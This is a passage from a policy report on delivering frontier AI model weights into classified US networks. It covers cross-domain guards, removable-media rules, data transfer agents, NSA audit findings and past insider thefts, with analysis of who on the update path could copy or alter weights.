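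The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects a cross-domain solution to monitor the volume of traffic as well, and to act when it passes a set threshold. A limit that suits documents would presumably stop a terabyte of weights. Giving weights their own inbound path would be safer than raising the limit for everything, and there is no reason to raise the outbound limit.

Even a 40-hour transfer is tolerable for a complete new model if the security review takes weeks. Hashing the file can take longer than sending it at 10 Gb/s. Transfer speed matters more for small, urgent updates. A 10-gigabyte classifier would cross a 1 Gb/s link in 80 seconds, while a courier takes about as long to deliver a small file as a large one.

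### Has anyone sent weights through a guard?

The nearest public precedent is Citadel, the US Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) platform for building and releasing software. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) announced in June 2025 that the agency could use an Amazon Web Services cross-domain solution to move data between Citadel's unclassified IL5 environment and its classified IL6 one. People had often made transfers of this kind by burning CDs and carrying them across by hand.

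The approval shows that the Defense Department will let an automated channel carry software between those two levels. Inference software, security patches and perhaps small classifiers are similar to what such a channel was built to carry. It is less clear whether the channel could carry a frontier model, since Mohseni gives no file sizes or speeds and does not mention weights.

Amazon also sells a service, Diode, that would in principle suit the purpose. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* describes it as transferring data between cloud environments in different security domains while keeping the data on Amazon's own infrastructure. DISA's announcement does not name the product that Citadel uses. If a developer's weights were moved this way, one company would run the sending cloud, the receiving cloud and the gateway between them, so the transfer's security would depend on that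 company's staff as much as a hand-carried transfer depends on its courier.

Other vendors are interested in the business. Everfox's webinar *Tech Talk* offers guidance on bringing model files into classified environments, including files in safetensors and GGUF, another common format for weights. It also promotes checking signatures on the high side. *Bridging the gap*, a commentary by two Everfox engineers in the trade publication Nextgov, works through an example of AI and cross-domain transfer, but there the AI tool is already on the classified network and the guard brings it images, video and text.

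Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored column from 2026, lists model weights among the things that now cross into disconnected networks. It describes an intake process that checks for malware, file type and origin, and involves two people where the rules require it. According to the column, almost no organisation keeps a lasting record of which version of which weights entered which network. Sonatype sells software for tracking this, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, and the column names no network or model. Its main example is open-weight models downloaded from public sites, whose developers aren't trying to keep the weights secret.

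There appears to be no public account of a named frontier model passing through a guard, although the weights of OpenAI's models in the classified cloud may well have arrived that way.

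## Who may use removable media on a classified network, and under what rules?

To deliver weights without a guard, someone has to plug a drive, card or disc into a classified machine. On SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, the main rule on removable media is Communications Tasking Order 10-133 (CTO 10-133), which US Cyber Command issued on 27 November 2010. It required writing to removable media to be disabled by default, with exceptions for named people and machines. Inspectors still enforce it. But loading a model only requires a computer to read the media, and the rules on reading are looser and more scattered.

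### Why writing is off by default

The Pentagon had banned removable media before, after malicious software on a thumb drive infected its computers in Iraq in 2008, as emptywheel's sceptical blog post *DOD, in 2015, After Next Big Leak* (2013) recounts. The 2010 order came after Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied whole databases onto a CD, so it was a response to secrets going out rather than malicious software coming in.

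In *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010), the U.S. Army Information Technology Agency told the offices it served that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur on classified networks". An order required every Defense Department organisation to disable writing to removable media on all its SIPRNet machines immediately, by any feasible means. The Army agency did so on 8 December, 11 days after the order.

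The order's definition of removable media includes CDs, DVDs, SD cards, MultiMediaCards, tape, flash memory and removable hard drives. It ends with "etc.", so it covers every portable medium that could practically carry frontier weights.

An office that still needed to write to removable media had to send the Army agency the names of the people and systems involved, along with a validated mission requirement. Only the agency's executive director could approve an exception, case by case.

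The order's definition leaves out backup tapes and discs, unless somebody intends to distribute them. It also leaves out hard drives that staff remove to comply with the rules of a SCIF, a room built for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The backup exemption is practical because servers need backups. But a routine backup of a server that runs a model may put the complete weights on a tape that the order doesn't cover, though other rules still require staff to label and guard it. A developer could ask the host to leave the weights out of routine backups, since they don't change between releases and one guarded copy is enough to restore them.

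Official documents are inconsistent about this exemption. *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval* (2011) is a form from Washington Headquarters Services (WHS), which supports the Pentagon's central offices. According to its instructions, the definition "includes" backups unless they are intended for distribution, which would exempt the tapes meant to leave. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* matches the Army's version, so the WHS form probably omits the word "not" by mistake.

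### The order in 2026

Under the checklist dated 17 June 2026, which STIG Viewer reproduces, inspectors check compliance with CTO 10-133A, a revised version of the order. They confirm that writing to removable media is off by default on every SIPRNet machine and that staff can turn it on only through device-control software. They also look for a current list of the people authorised to transfer data from the network, and for written procedures approved by the authorising official, who accepts the risk of running the system. A failure counts as medium severity. The check also applies at fixed facilities in the field, but not to urgent, short-term operations that don't have them yet.

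Besides CTO 10-133A, the checklist cites three other tasking orders (CTO 09-002, 10-004A and 10-084A), the Defense Department's manual on protecting classified information, the federal rules for contractors, and NSA's manual on sanitising storage devices.

The policy with the widest reach is CNSSP 26, *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media*. CNSS, the interagency committee that sets security policy for classified and other national security systems, wrote it for departments and agencies across the government. They must track and audit every data transfer, account for all removable media they acquire, and carry out scheduled and random inspections. CNSS leaves detailed guidance to each department. CTO 10-133 applies only to SIPRNet, so a host running a model on JWICS, the Top Secret network, would presumably follow CNSSP 26 and its own agency's rules instead.

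### Reading a drive and writing to one

When a data transfer agent loads a model, the classified machine reads from the drive, whereas copying the model out would require the machine to write to one. Device-control software can allow reading and block writing, and CTO 10-133 restricts only writing. A host can therefore load a new model every month without needing an exception.

This suits the developer because the machine that receives the weights can have writing to removable media disabled throughout, so permission to load a model doesn't include the ability to copy one. A developer that wants this should request it explicitly, because the host might find it convenient to use a machine that already has a write exception for other work.

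Two kinds of delivery do involve writing to a drive. In the two-drive handover, the host writes the weights to its own drive, but the order doesn't cover that copy because the staging machine isn't on SIPRNet. Moving a model from SIPRNet up to JWICS means writing the whole model to a drive on SIPRNet, which needs an exception. Carrying a fresh copy from the low side directly to JWICS would be safer, but it requires another delivery from the developer.

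The published rules on reading from removable media, such as NSA's rule to scan media at every use and DISA's advice against outside media, are mostly about malicious software. CNSS also requires restrictions on what software can run, to make it harder for malicious code to enter through removable media. The Defense Security Service told contractors to use NSA's File Sanitization Tool to scan all flash media moving to or from a system connected to SIPRNet. But the heading above that instruction in its checklist limits it to flash media used for "writing off SIPRNET", so a contractor who only brought data in might reasonably skip the scan.

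It is less clear who may bring data in. The 2026 checklist concerns people who transfer data from SIPRNet, and it covers only classified data, which a drive of commercial weights may not contain on arrival. The WHS form has sections for writing to removable media on SIPRNet and for moving data from a higher classification to a lower one, but none for moving data from lower to higher. NSA's data transfer agents need approval to move data in either direction, so loading a model at NSA would require an approved agent. A SIPRNet host may well have the same rule in its local procedures, but a developer can't assume so.

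### Fourteen hundred discs or one card

The 2010 definition makes no distinction between a CD and a memory card. That is reasonable for documents. A page of plain text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a 700-megabyte CD holds more than 200,000 pages, enough for a very damaging leak. For the illustrative one-terabyte model, the medium matters a great deal:

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 700 megabytes per disc ≈ 1,429 discs

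Stacked without cases, those CDs would be about 1.7 metres high. Burning them at five minutes each would take one person 119 hours, or about three working weeks, and an incomplete copy of the model wouldn't run. The same model fits on a one-terabyte microSD card about the size of a fingernail. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second would take less than three hours.

An exception that lets someone write CDs therefore puts the host's documents at risk but poses very little risk to a large model. An exception for memory cards or portable drives puts both at risk. The WHS form has a field for the type of media, so the approving official can tell these cases apart. But the form has no field for whether the machine can reach a file of frontier weights, so the official may not know that.

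Discs offer no such protection for small files, since a 10-gigabyte classifier fits on three DVDs. A host also can't restrict all its machines to discs, because a couriered model has to arrive on a drive, and at least one machine must be able to read that drive.

### How someone becomes a data transfer agent

DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*, a template for contractors that run classified systems, requires three signatures to appoint an agent. A manager requests the appointment and promises to have staff move data out of the classified environment "only when absolutely necessary". The candidate confirms attending training and accepts responsibility for following the procedures. A security manager or officer then certifies that the candidate has "extensive knowledge" of the relevant classification guides, which set out what information is classified and at what level.

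On SIPRNet, the Defense Security Service (DCSA's former name) also wanted contractors to get a letter from their government customer that accepted the risk and authorised named employees to write data from the network. Each new employee needed a new letter. The checklist was voluntary, but it shows that an agent needn't be a government employee. If a cloud company runs the classified region that hosts a model, the agent who loads the model could work for that company.

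Once appointed, the agent works from individual requests. On the WHS form, a person who wants to write to removable media on SIPRNet gives the computer's name and location, the type of media, and the device's serial and barcode numbers. WHS denies any request that lacks a written justification based on the organisation's mission. The IT manager must sign, and so must the official responsible for accepting the risk or that official's representative. To move data to a less classified network, the requester describes the subject of the data, names both networks and explains what would happen if WHS refused. A supervisor and a data transfer authority sign that version of the request. All these people approve the transfer in advance, and the form has no space for a witness to the copying.

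The agent then reviews the material, scans the media and records the transfer. The Defense Security Service's log has fields for:

- the date and time;
- the document's subject, type and size;
- the person who wanted the data and the person who copied it;
- the name and serial number of the computer that wrote the media.

Finally, the agent labels the media. Under both DCSA's template and NSA's policy, media from a classified system take the label of the most highly classified data on that system, unless the agent follows a special procedure for moving data to a lower level. The template authorises that procedure for plain text, HTML, JPEG, BMP and GIF files. Model weights aren't stored in any of these formats, so an agent who followed the unmodified template could not copy a model from a Secret system and label the drive unclassified. However, contractors may adapt the template, and a label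 doesn't stop anyone from copying the file to the drive.

### What the agent can tell about a file

This training prepares people to judge documents. An agent who knows the classification guides well can open a report, notice a paragraph that should be marked Secret, and refuse to move the report, but that knowledge is almost useless for judging a file of weights.

| What the agent needs to know | With a document | With a file of weights |
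|---|---|---|
| Is this the file in the request? | Open it and read it | Compare its name, size and hash with the signed manifest |
| Does it contain classified information? | Compare the text with the classification guide | Rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model and on records of where the file has been |
| Is there anything harmful in it? | Scan it and look for hidden content | Scan it and check the format, which won't reveal a hidden behaviour |
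| Does the host want this version? | Check the title and date | Compare the manifest with a written order from the host |

For the items in the right-hand column, the agent mostly checks that other people's statements agree. The developer vouches for the weights, the host's programme office confirms which version it ordered, and the hash links both statements to the file on the drive. These checks require more care than expertise. They would catch a swapped drive or an outdated version, but not a model that someone altered before the developer signed it.

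Two small, inexpensive changes could make the paperwork better suited to model weights. One is to add a field to the Defense Security Service's log for a hash, the only short entry that would identify a model's exact contents. The other is to teach agents to verify a digital signature.

Even an agent who can't judge the weights handles complete copies of them, so the developer has a strong interest in how many agents a host has and whether the host knows who they are.

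### What auditors found at NSA in 2016

The best public evidence on this comes from NSA, which has more technical expertise than most hosts. In June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, the agency began Secure the Net, a programme of 40 security measures. NSA's director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

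Congress asked for an independent check, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). From January to July 2016, the auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, choosing ones they considered particularly important for securing network access and guarding against insiders. They visited NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. The sites were not a statistical sample, so the findings don't give failure rates for the whole agency.

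NSA had effectively implemented two of the seven measures. It had designed a new model for system administration, with tiers of access, and it had counted its system administrators and removed special access from those who didn't need it.

NSA had partly implemented two more measures. One required two authorised people for access to data centres and machine rooms, but the auditors found unlocked server racks at the Texas, Utah and North Carolina sites, and NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. The other required administrators to log in with two forms of authentication, but NSA had not extended this to all its high-risk users. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*, written when a redacted version of the audit report came out in 2017, slightly overstated NSA's progress by counting all four measures as implemented.

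NSA had not effectively implemented the other three:

- using technology to monitor everything that privileged users do;
- reducing the number of privileged users, who have more access than ordinary users;
- reducing the number of data transfer agents.

NSA's records showed the reduction in agents as complete in March 2014, but officials couldn't give the auditors before-and-after figures despite repeated requests. NSA had not known how many agents it had before the programme began, because it kept the list by hand and the list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Motherboard pointed out that the agency therefore had no reliable list of who could use removable media when Snowden left with his thumb drives. Officials later gave an estimate but acknowledged that they couldn't support it.

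In January 2014, NSA started over and required everyone who wanted to be an agent to apply, which was a sensible way to build a trustworthy list. By March, officials had compared the number of applications with their own unsupported estimate of the earlier number of agents, concluded that the total had fallen, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents rose steadily over the next 12 months, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General.

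The published version of the audit omits these counts, so readers can't tell how large the increase was. Some of the totals may also count people twice, because one person at NSA could be both a general agent, whose main job was moving data, and a privileged agent, who used removable media for administrative work.

NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that, despite the measure's name, the aim had been to overhaul the process and vet every agent. That explanation has some merit, because a long list of vetted people is safer than a short list that nobody can find, and an agency whose work is growing may need more agents. But the same official said NSA had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning how to reduce them. In some cases, officials wrote the internal report on a measure only after they had reported the measure as complete.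 If NSA didn't work out how many agents it needed, it could hardly tell whether it had too many.

Gregory Smithberger, NSA's chief information officer, agreed with all the recommendations but objected to some of the wording. He asked the auditors to describe the agency's approach as "tactical" or "reactionary", given the urgency after the leak, and he argued that no organisation can eliminate the risk from insiders. In his written response, he called the progress "a good news story". The auditors accepted that the circumstances had been urgent but kept their text.

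The auditors had also recommended that the people who approve agents follow consistent procedures based on mission needs, and that NSA periodically compare its number of agents with the number it needs. Smithberger agreed but did not specify how NSA would make approvals consistent, so the auditors asked him to provide details by 27 September 2016.

### What later inspections found

NSA's inspector general has since reported problems with removable media several times. In 2018, inspectors found that staff were using flash drives without scanning them for viruses, according to The Hill's *NSA watchdog finds ‘many issues of non-compliance’ in agency’s data handling*.

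The same problem was still unresolved three years later, when the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) listed removable media that staff had not properly scanned among its significant outstanding findings. The report also listed flawed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, one of the measures that NSA had only partly implemented in 2016. Scanning is the main published control on reading a drive, so failures in scanning directly affect how safely a host could bring in a model and its software.

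A separate audit of removable media also had unresolved recommendations in 2021. The inspector general warned that failing to manage and monitor imports and exports could compromise classified information or let malicious software reach critical networks. NSA responded that it had technical and administrative controls and was improving the process, with a review due by 30 December 2021. Six months later, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) listed the review as due by 30 September 2022 and still included the findings on scanning and two-person access.

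A congressionally required audit of NSA's security and counterintelligence staff found increased risks in areas including the "introduction or removal of classified material". The inspector general kept the details out of the public version and made 15 recommendations.

According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), an independent accounting firm found that the agency's information security programme did not meet the government's definition of effective, a rating of at least 4 out of 5, as of 31 May 2025. The firm attributed its 13 findings to management's failure to apply and enforce security policies consistently. The public summary of its work does not mention removable media.

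The inspector general now lists open recommendations, some dating back to 2011, only by number, so an outsider can't readily tell whether NSA has resolved the ones on removable media. A developer preparing to send weights to a classified host would have to ask the host how many data transfer agents it has, when someone last checked the list of agents, and which of its machines can write to media that hold more than a disc.

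## How have insiders taken data out on removable media?

Chelsea Manning's job in Iraq came with access to SIPRNet on computers that could burn discs. Manning used recordable CDs to copy hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables, and in 2010 gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. The authorities found out months after the first copying, when a hacker Manning had confided in online reported the conversation. The leak led to the ban on writing to removable media.

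Edward Snowden and Joshua Schulte, the next two insiders whose leaks made world headlines, took their files from networks that the 2010 ban doesn't cover.

### Snowden and the NSA

Snowden's files came from NSANet, the NSA's internal network, and from JWICS, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). He worked as a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii and began downloading files in bulk on 12 July 2012. The committee found that none of his methods of gathering them required advanced computer skills. He used download tools that were on the network for administrators' legitimate work, searched colleagues' storage with his administrator's access, and persuaded several colleagues to share their login credentials. He collected the files inside the network, then copied them to removable media. The published review omits most details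 of the copying.

Snowden removed the roughly 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. His job included moving large amounts of data between servers, so the copying looked routine and NSA's monitoring raised no alarm. One fellow administrator did notice that Snowden's personal network drive was unusually full and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and the matter apparently went no further.

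Someone whose job is loading AI models would have an equally good excuse for moving terabytes. An alarm triggered by unusual data volume would be of little use against that person on delivery days, though it could still work on other days.

In March 2013 Snowden moved to a new contractor job at a different NSA building. His new desk lacked the type of workstation he had been using to remove files, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old office after hours, though his new work gave him no reason to go there. A check comparing building access with job duties might have caught this, even though the network monitoring had not.

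Vetting had already missed warning signs about Snowden. His managers at the CIA had repeatedly counselled him about his conduct, but NSA found nothing negative in the shared clearance database when it approved him in 2009. A contractor's background reinvestigation, completed in 2011, did not verify his CIA employment or consult his supervisors there. A host that vets its data transfer agents relies on the same kind of records.

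In May 2013 Snowden told his employer he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. The employer started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to NSA on 5 June, the day the first newspaper article appeared and almost 11 months after the bulk downloads began.

The committee's review is openly hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him or his direct colleagues. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called it "a dishonest report", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. But Wizner's quoted objections are about Snowden's character and whether the leak did any harm, not about how he took the files out.

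### The CIA's hacking tools

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of files about the software that the CIA used to break into phones, televisions and other devices. The CIA's internal *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016, and described the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history.

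A jury later convicted Schulte, a software developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence who had also been a temporary administrator of one of its servers. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a colleague. In April he used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he no longer worked on. The agency noticed, warned him and ordered those powers transferred to another division. But Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open. On 20 April he used it to restore his access, copy the development archives from the backups and delete hundreds of log files.

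Shortly before the theft, the CIA had identified Schulte as a risk and tried to take away the access he went on to use. Workplace disputes are a weak warning sign because they are common and thefts are rare, although Snowden's bulk downloads also began a few weeks after an argument with managers. Schulte's earlier misuse of his powers was a much stronger reason to act.

The task force put much of the blame on the network. Schulte's unit built its tools on DevLAN, a development network outside the CIA's main IT system, where day-to-day security had become "woefully lax". Users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were open to people who didn't need them for their work. DevLAN had "no effective removable media controls" and no user activity monitoring, which records what each person does on a system.

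Even so, DevLAN was certified and accredited, and it met every CIA requirement in force at the time. Individual units ran networks for their own work, known as "mission systems", and the CIA required less of these than of its main network. Security reviews and training for people with powerful access also focused on the main network and left out the administrators of mission systems. Units had set up their own systems to move quickly, and the task force accepted that this often met a real need.

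A unit eager to get a new AI model running could easily make the same choice. A developer that hears a host's network is accredited should ask whether the accreditation required activity monitoring and limits on removable media. DevLAN's accreditation did not require monitoring and did not produce effective limits on removable media.

The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, ten and a half months after it happened. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

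The estimate of the loss ranges from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes for the same reason. DevLAN had too few records for the task force to work out what had left. The lower figure is too small to include the illustrative one-terabyte model, while the upper figure is enough for 34 copies. With records this poor, a host that suspected a theft could not tell the model's developer whether the model had been taken.

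One archive may have escaped. The "Gold" folder held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, and gave three reasons:

- the folder was better protected than the rest;
- WikiLeaks was publishing older material, although Gold held newer versions that were easier to use;
- at "several terabytes", the folder was harder to export.

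Gold is the closest match in this case to a file of frontier weights, because it was large, finished and ready to use. But size was only one of the reasons for the task force's judgement, and it can't have been decisive, because the task force's upper estimate for the whole theft is far larger than several terabytes. The judgement also concerns what WikiLeaks held, which may be less than what Schulte took. The Justice Department later said that he had stolen the unit's "entire" tool development archives, but that may refer to different files and doesn't settle whether he took Gold.

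It is also unclear how the files left the building. The Justice Department says Schulte sent them to WikiLeaks from his home computer, but doesn't explain how they got there from the CIA network. A reader's comment under *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes emptywheel's account of the trial. According to that account, prosecutors presented evidence that Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation, and that he later tried to make sure that one terabyte of data had transferred properly. If so, he was handling about as much data as the illustrative model contains. This evidence is third-hand, though, and removable media remains the likely but unproven route.

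Schulte denied the theft. His first jury, in 2020, deadlocked on the most serious charges. At the retrial in 2022, he argued that "hundreds of people" had access and could have stolen the files (Neumeister, 2022, *Ex-CIA engineer convicted in massive release of classified information*). The second jury didn't accept this, but the shared passwords help to explain why he could make the argument. When several people use one administrator account, a log can record what the account did without identifying who did it. Schulte's 40-year sentence is the longest to date for an unauthorised disclosure outside traditional spying for a foreign state, according to RCFP, a press-freedom group.

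### Thefts that took years, and one that took a day

Harold Martin may have taken more data than Schulte, over a much longer period. He was a contractor who worked for at least seven companies at several government agencies. He took paper and digital files from the late 1990s until August 2016 and kept them in his home and car, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. SiliconANGLE's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stealing secret documents* (2019) reported that investigators found 50 terabytes of government data in his possession. The judge acknowledged there was no evidence that Martin meant to pass any of it on, according to DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019). The Justice Department did not specify which media he used or which control should have stopped him.

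Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, also took Top Secret material home on paper and in digital form from 2010 to March 2015, according to the Justice Department (2018). He continued for 21 months after Snowden's leak, which prompted NSA to start its 40 new security measures.

Courts have sentenced two more insiders since the start of 2025. One was Hasaan Arshad, an intern at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. On 24 August 2022 he used a mobile phone to remove top secret material from a computer system, then moved it to his home computer, according to the BBC's *GCHQ intern who took secret data home jailed*. He said he did it "out of curiosity". Mishcon de Reya's *GCHQ ex‑intern jailed for data theft* (2025) put the volume at 61.8 gigabytes. The Crown Prosecution Service said police found the data on an external hard drive 29 days after he took it.

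Arshad's copying was discovered much faster than in the American cases, but he was an intern using a phone, a device that almost everybody owns. Accounts differ on whether the phone was his own or issued by GCHQ. A phone can hold copied files just as a portable drive can. The American order of 2010 doesn't name phones in its list of removable media, though its mention of flash memory would presumably cover them.

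Peter Williams's case is the closest to the theft of a commercial AI model. Williams was a general manager at an American defence contractor that sold hacking software only to the US government and selected allies. Over three years he stole eight components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026) reported that investigators accused him of using an external hard drive, and that the broker paid him $1.3 million between 2022 and July 2025. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. He signed contracts with the broker that promised further payments for continued support.

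Williams stole from the supplier, so a government customer's rules on its own networks would not necessarily have stopped him. Manning and Snowden wanted the public to see what they had taken, whereas Williams was selling tools that worked best for the buyer if nobody knew they were missing. A buyer of stolen weights would probably also want the theft kept secret.

### Are weights harder to steal than documents?

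A small part of a stolen document collection can do damage. The House Intelligence Committee reported that by August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the documents Snowden removed, which is fewer than 1,500. Yet the committee estimated that the US government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars dealing with the consequences. The broker in Williams's case paid for just eight components. Part of a model is much less useful, because every answer depends on calculations that run through all the model's layers. A thief might still be able to use a file with small gaps, but a tenth of the weights would be close to worthless.

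Size therefore protects a model more than it protects a collection of documents. How much it protects depends on how much data insiders can carry out. The committee gave the number of documents Snowden took but not their size in bytes. It also reported that a printed copy would make a pile more than three miles high, which is about 48 million pages at a tenth of a millimetre per sheet. Plain text takes about 3 kilobytes a page, and the CIA task force's conversion from gigabytes to Microsoft Word pages implies about 15.5 kilobytes. Snowden's documents would then total between 145 and 750 gigabytes. This estimate is very rough because scans and images take up more space.

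| Theft | Volume | Compared with a 1-terabyte model | Time from first known theft to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arshad | 61.8 gigabytes | 6 per cent | 29 days at most |
| Snowden | roughly 145 to 750 gigabytes | 15 to 75 per cent | almost 11 months |
| Schulte, lower estimate | 180 gigabytes | 18 per cent | ten and a half months |
| Schulte, upper estimate | 34 terabytes | 34 times | ten and a half months |
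| Martin | 50 terabytes | 50 times | nearly two decades |

At least one insider accumulated far more data than the illustrative model contains, and a second may have done so. A thief doesn't have to take a large file all at once. Martin took 50 terabytes over about 18 years, an average of 2.8 terabytes a year, and at that pace the model would take a little over four months. The average is misleading, since storage devices held very little in the 1990s and he probably took most of the data later.

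Slow theft is less useful for AI models than for documents. A diplomatic cable can be embarrassing decades after somebody wrote it, but the leading AI model changes every few weeks, so someone who took two years to remove a model would end up with a badly outdated one.

Portable storage has also grown since the CIA theft. In 2017, the task force reasonably thought that several terabytes were harder to export, but a single pocket-sized drive can now hold that much. If the same theft happened today, the size of the Gold folder would be much weaker evidence that it had not been taken.

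Weights are in some respects easier to steal than documents, because a thief needs only one known set of files, and the people who run the model have to know where it is. Snowden had to search widely for the files he took, and he took so many that the committee thought even he probably didn't know everything in them.

A developer whose model weights are stolen also has fewer options than an agency that loses secrets. When an agency learns its secrets have been stolen, it can change or abandon the programmes they describe, as the Justice Department noted in Martin's case. This is expensive, but it makes the stolen material less useful. A developer can only release a better model, which makes the stolen one less valuable but does not stop anyone from running it.

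### What the public cases leave out

Most of these cases came to light because the thief talked, published the material or kept it at home where police could find it. People who quietly pass files to a foreign government are probably under-represented, and their thefts may take longer to discover than the ones in the table. But the public seldom hears about it when a disabled port or a suspicious colleague stops a theft, so the known cases probably make the controls look worse than they are. There is no public count of attempts, so nobody outside government can work out how often they succeed.

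Even the known cases are only partly public, often by chance. The CIA task force's report became public because prosecutors used it as evidence against Schulte. Senator Ron Wyden's office then obtained a redacted copy, as Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* explained. Wyden said Congress had been wrong to exempt the intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity standards that other federal agencies must follow. When a thief pleads guilty, the agency may never have to publish anything comparable. The Martin and Pho cases both ended in guilty pleas, and the official accounts of them contain almost nothing about which controls failed.

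Some well-known leaks used methods that would not work for model weights. Martin and Pho both took paper home, and other leakers have photographed documents. Printed at two characters per byte, the illustrative model would fill about 670 million pages. A count of past leaks from classified networks would therefore overstate the number of methods that could work against weights.

There appears to be no public case of an insider taking frontier weights from a classified network. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people have had the opportunity, and not for long. The weights of o3, for example, reached Los Alamos only in May 2025. The thefts by Snowden and Schulte each went undiscovered for more than ten months, and they came to light when they did because the files reached the press or WikiLeaks.

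## Where could an insider misuse the delivery and update path?

Snowden and Schulte both copied files from networks where they already had accounts. Delivering a model gives more people access to it, on machines and drives outside the network where it will run. Some of those people could copy the model, and some could change it before it is first used.

Each new version exposes the weights to insiders again, because an update usually replaces all of them. Anthropic says it can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one completely. The government did not dispute this in the lawsuit over its ban on the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

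Anthropic hands each new model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations before approving it. Once the model is running, Anthropic can't access it, change it or see what users ask it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported from a court filing that the company has no "kill switch" either. An insider at Anthropic who wanted to affect what the host runs would therefore have to act before the handover. OpenAI's staff may have access for longer, since the company has promised cleared engineers on the government's side.

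### Six people and one update

Suppose a developer sends a new version of the illustrative one-terabyte model to a Secret network. A release engineer gathers and hashes the files. A key custodian signs the manifest and holds the key that decrypts the delivery. Either a courier carries the files on a drive, or a guard controlled by a guard administrator passes them across. If the files arrive on a drive, a data transfer agent loads them. A host administrator runs the machines that serve the model.

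In the table, "rule" means a published requirement that applies to at least some American hosts. "Practice" means a sensible measure that the developer would have to adopt on its own or negotiate.

| Person | Could copy | Could change | Existing control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | The readable weights | Any file, before signing | Practice: access limits and review at the developer | Altered files with a valid signature |
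| Key custodian | Nothing alone, but could make a stolen encrypted copy readable | The manifest, by signing a false one | Practice: separate custody of the keys and the drive | Collusion with someone who has the files |
| Courier | The encrypted drive | The drive, by swapping or damaging it | Practice: encryption, seals, receipts and a signature check on arrival | A copy that becomes readable if the key leaks |
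| Guard administrator | Temporary copies, readable if the guard decrypts them | The filter rules, or files after inspection | Rule: approved product, logging and annual reaccreditation | Weakened filters and uncounted copies |
| Data transfer agent | The readable copy in the staging area | Files between the check and the loading | Rule: formal appointment, media scans and a transfer log | One person may copy and check the files without a witness |
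| Host administrator | The installed model and its backups | The software, the configuration or the version that runs | Rule: writing to removable media is off by default on SIPRNet | Access that lasts all year |

The courier is the most conspicuous insider, but probably among the least dangerous if the developer has encrypted the drive properly. The release engineer and the host administrator handle readable files as part of their ordinary work, and armed guards and locked briefcases don't stop them from misusing those files.

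These protections also depend on six different people doing the six jobs. A small release team might let one person both prepare the files and sign them, which would remove the only check on that person's work. At the other end, a data transfer agent who also administers the staging machine could alter the record of what happened there.

The six may work for four employers: the developer, a prime contractor, a cloud provider and the government. Vetting is uneven across them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But that clearance applies to the company, and a release engineer who works only on unclassified weights in the developer's own data centre may not need a personal one.

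### How often the path opens

Monthly updates to four sites make 48 crossings a year:

12 updates × 4 sites = 48 crossings

The real number depends on how often developers release models and how quickly the Pentagon wants them. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that it could deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. The 30-day passage does not mention or exempt classified networks, but elsewhere in the memo Hegseth calls for leading models "at all classification levels".

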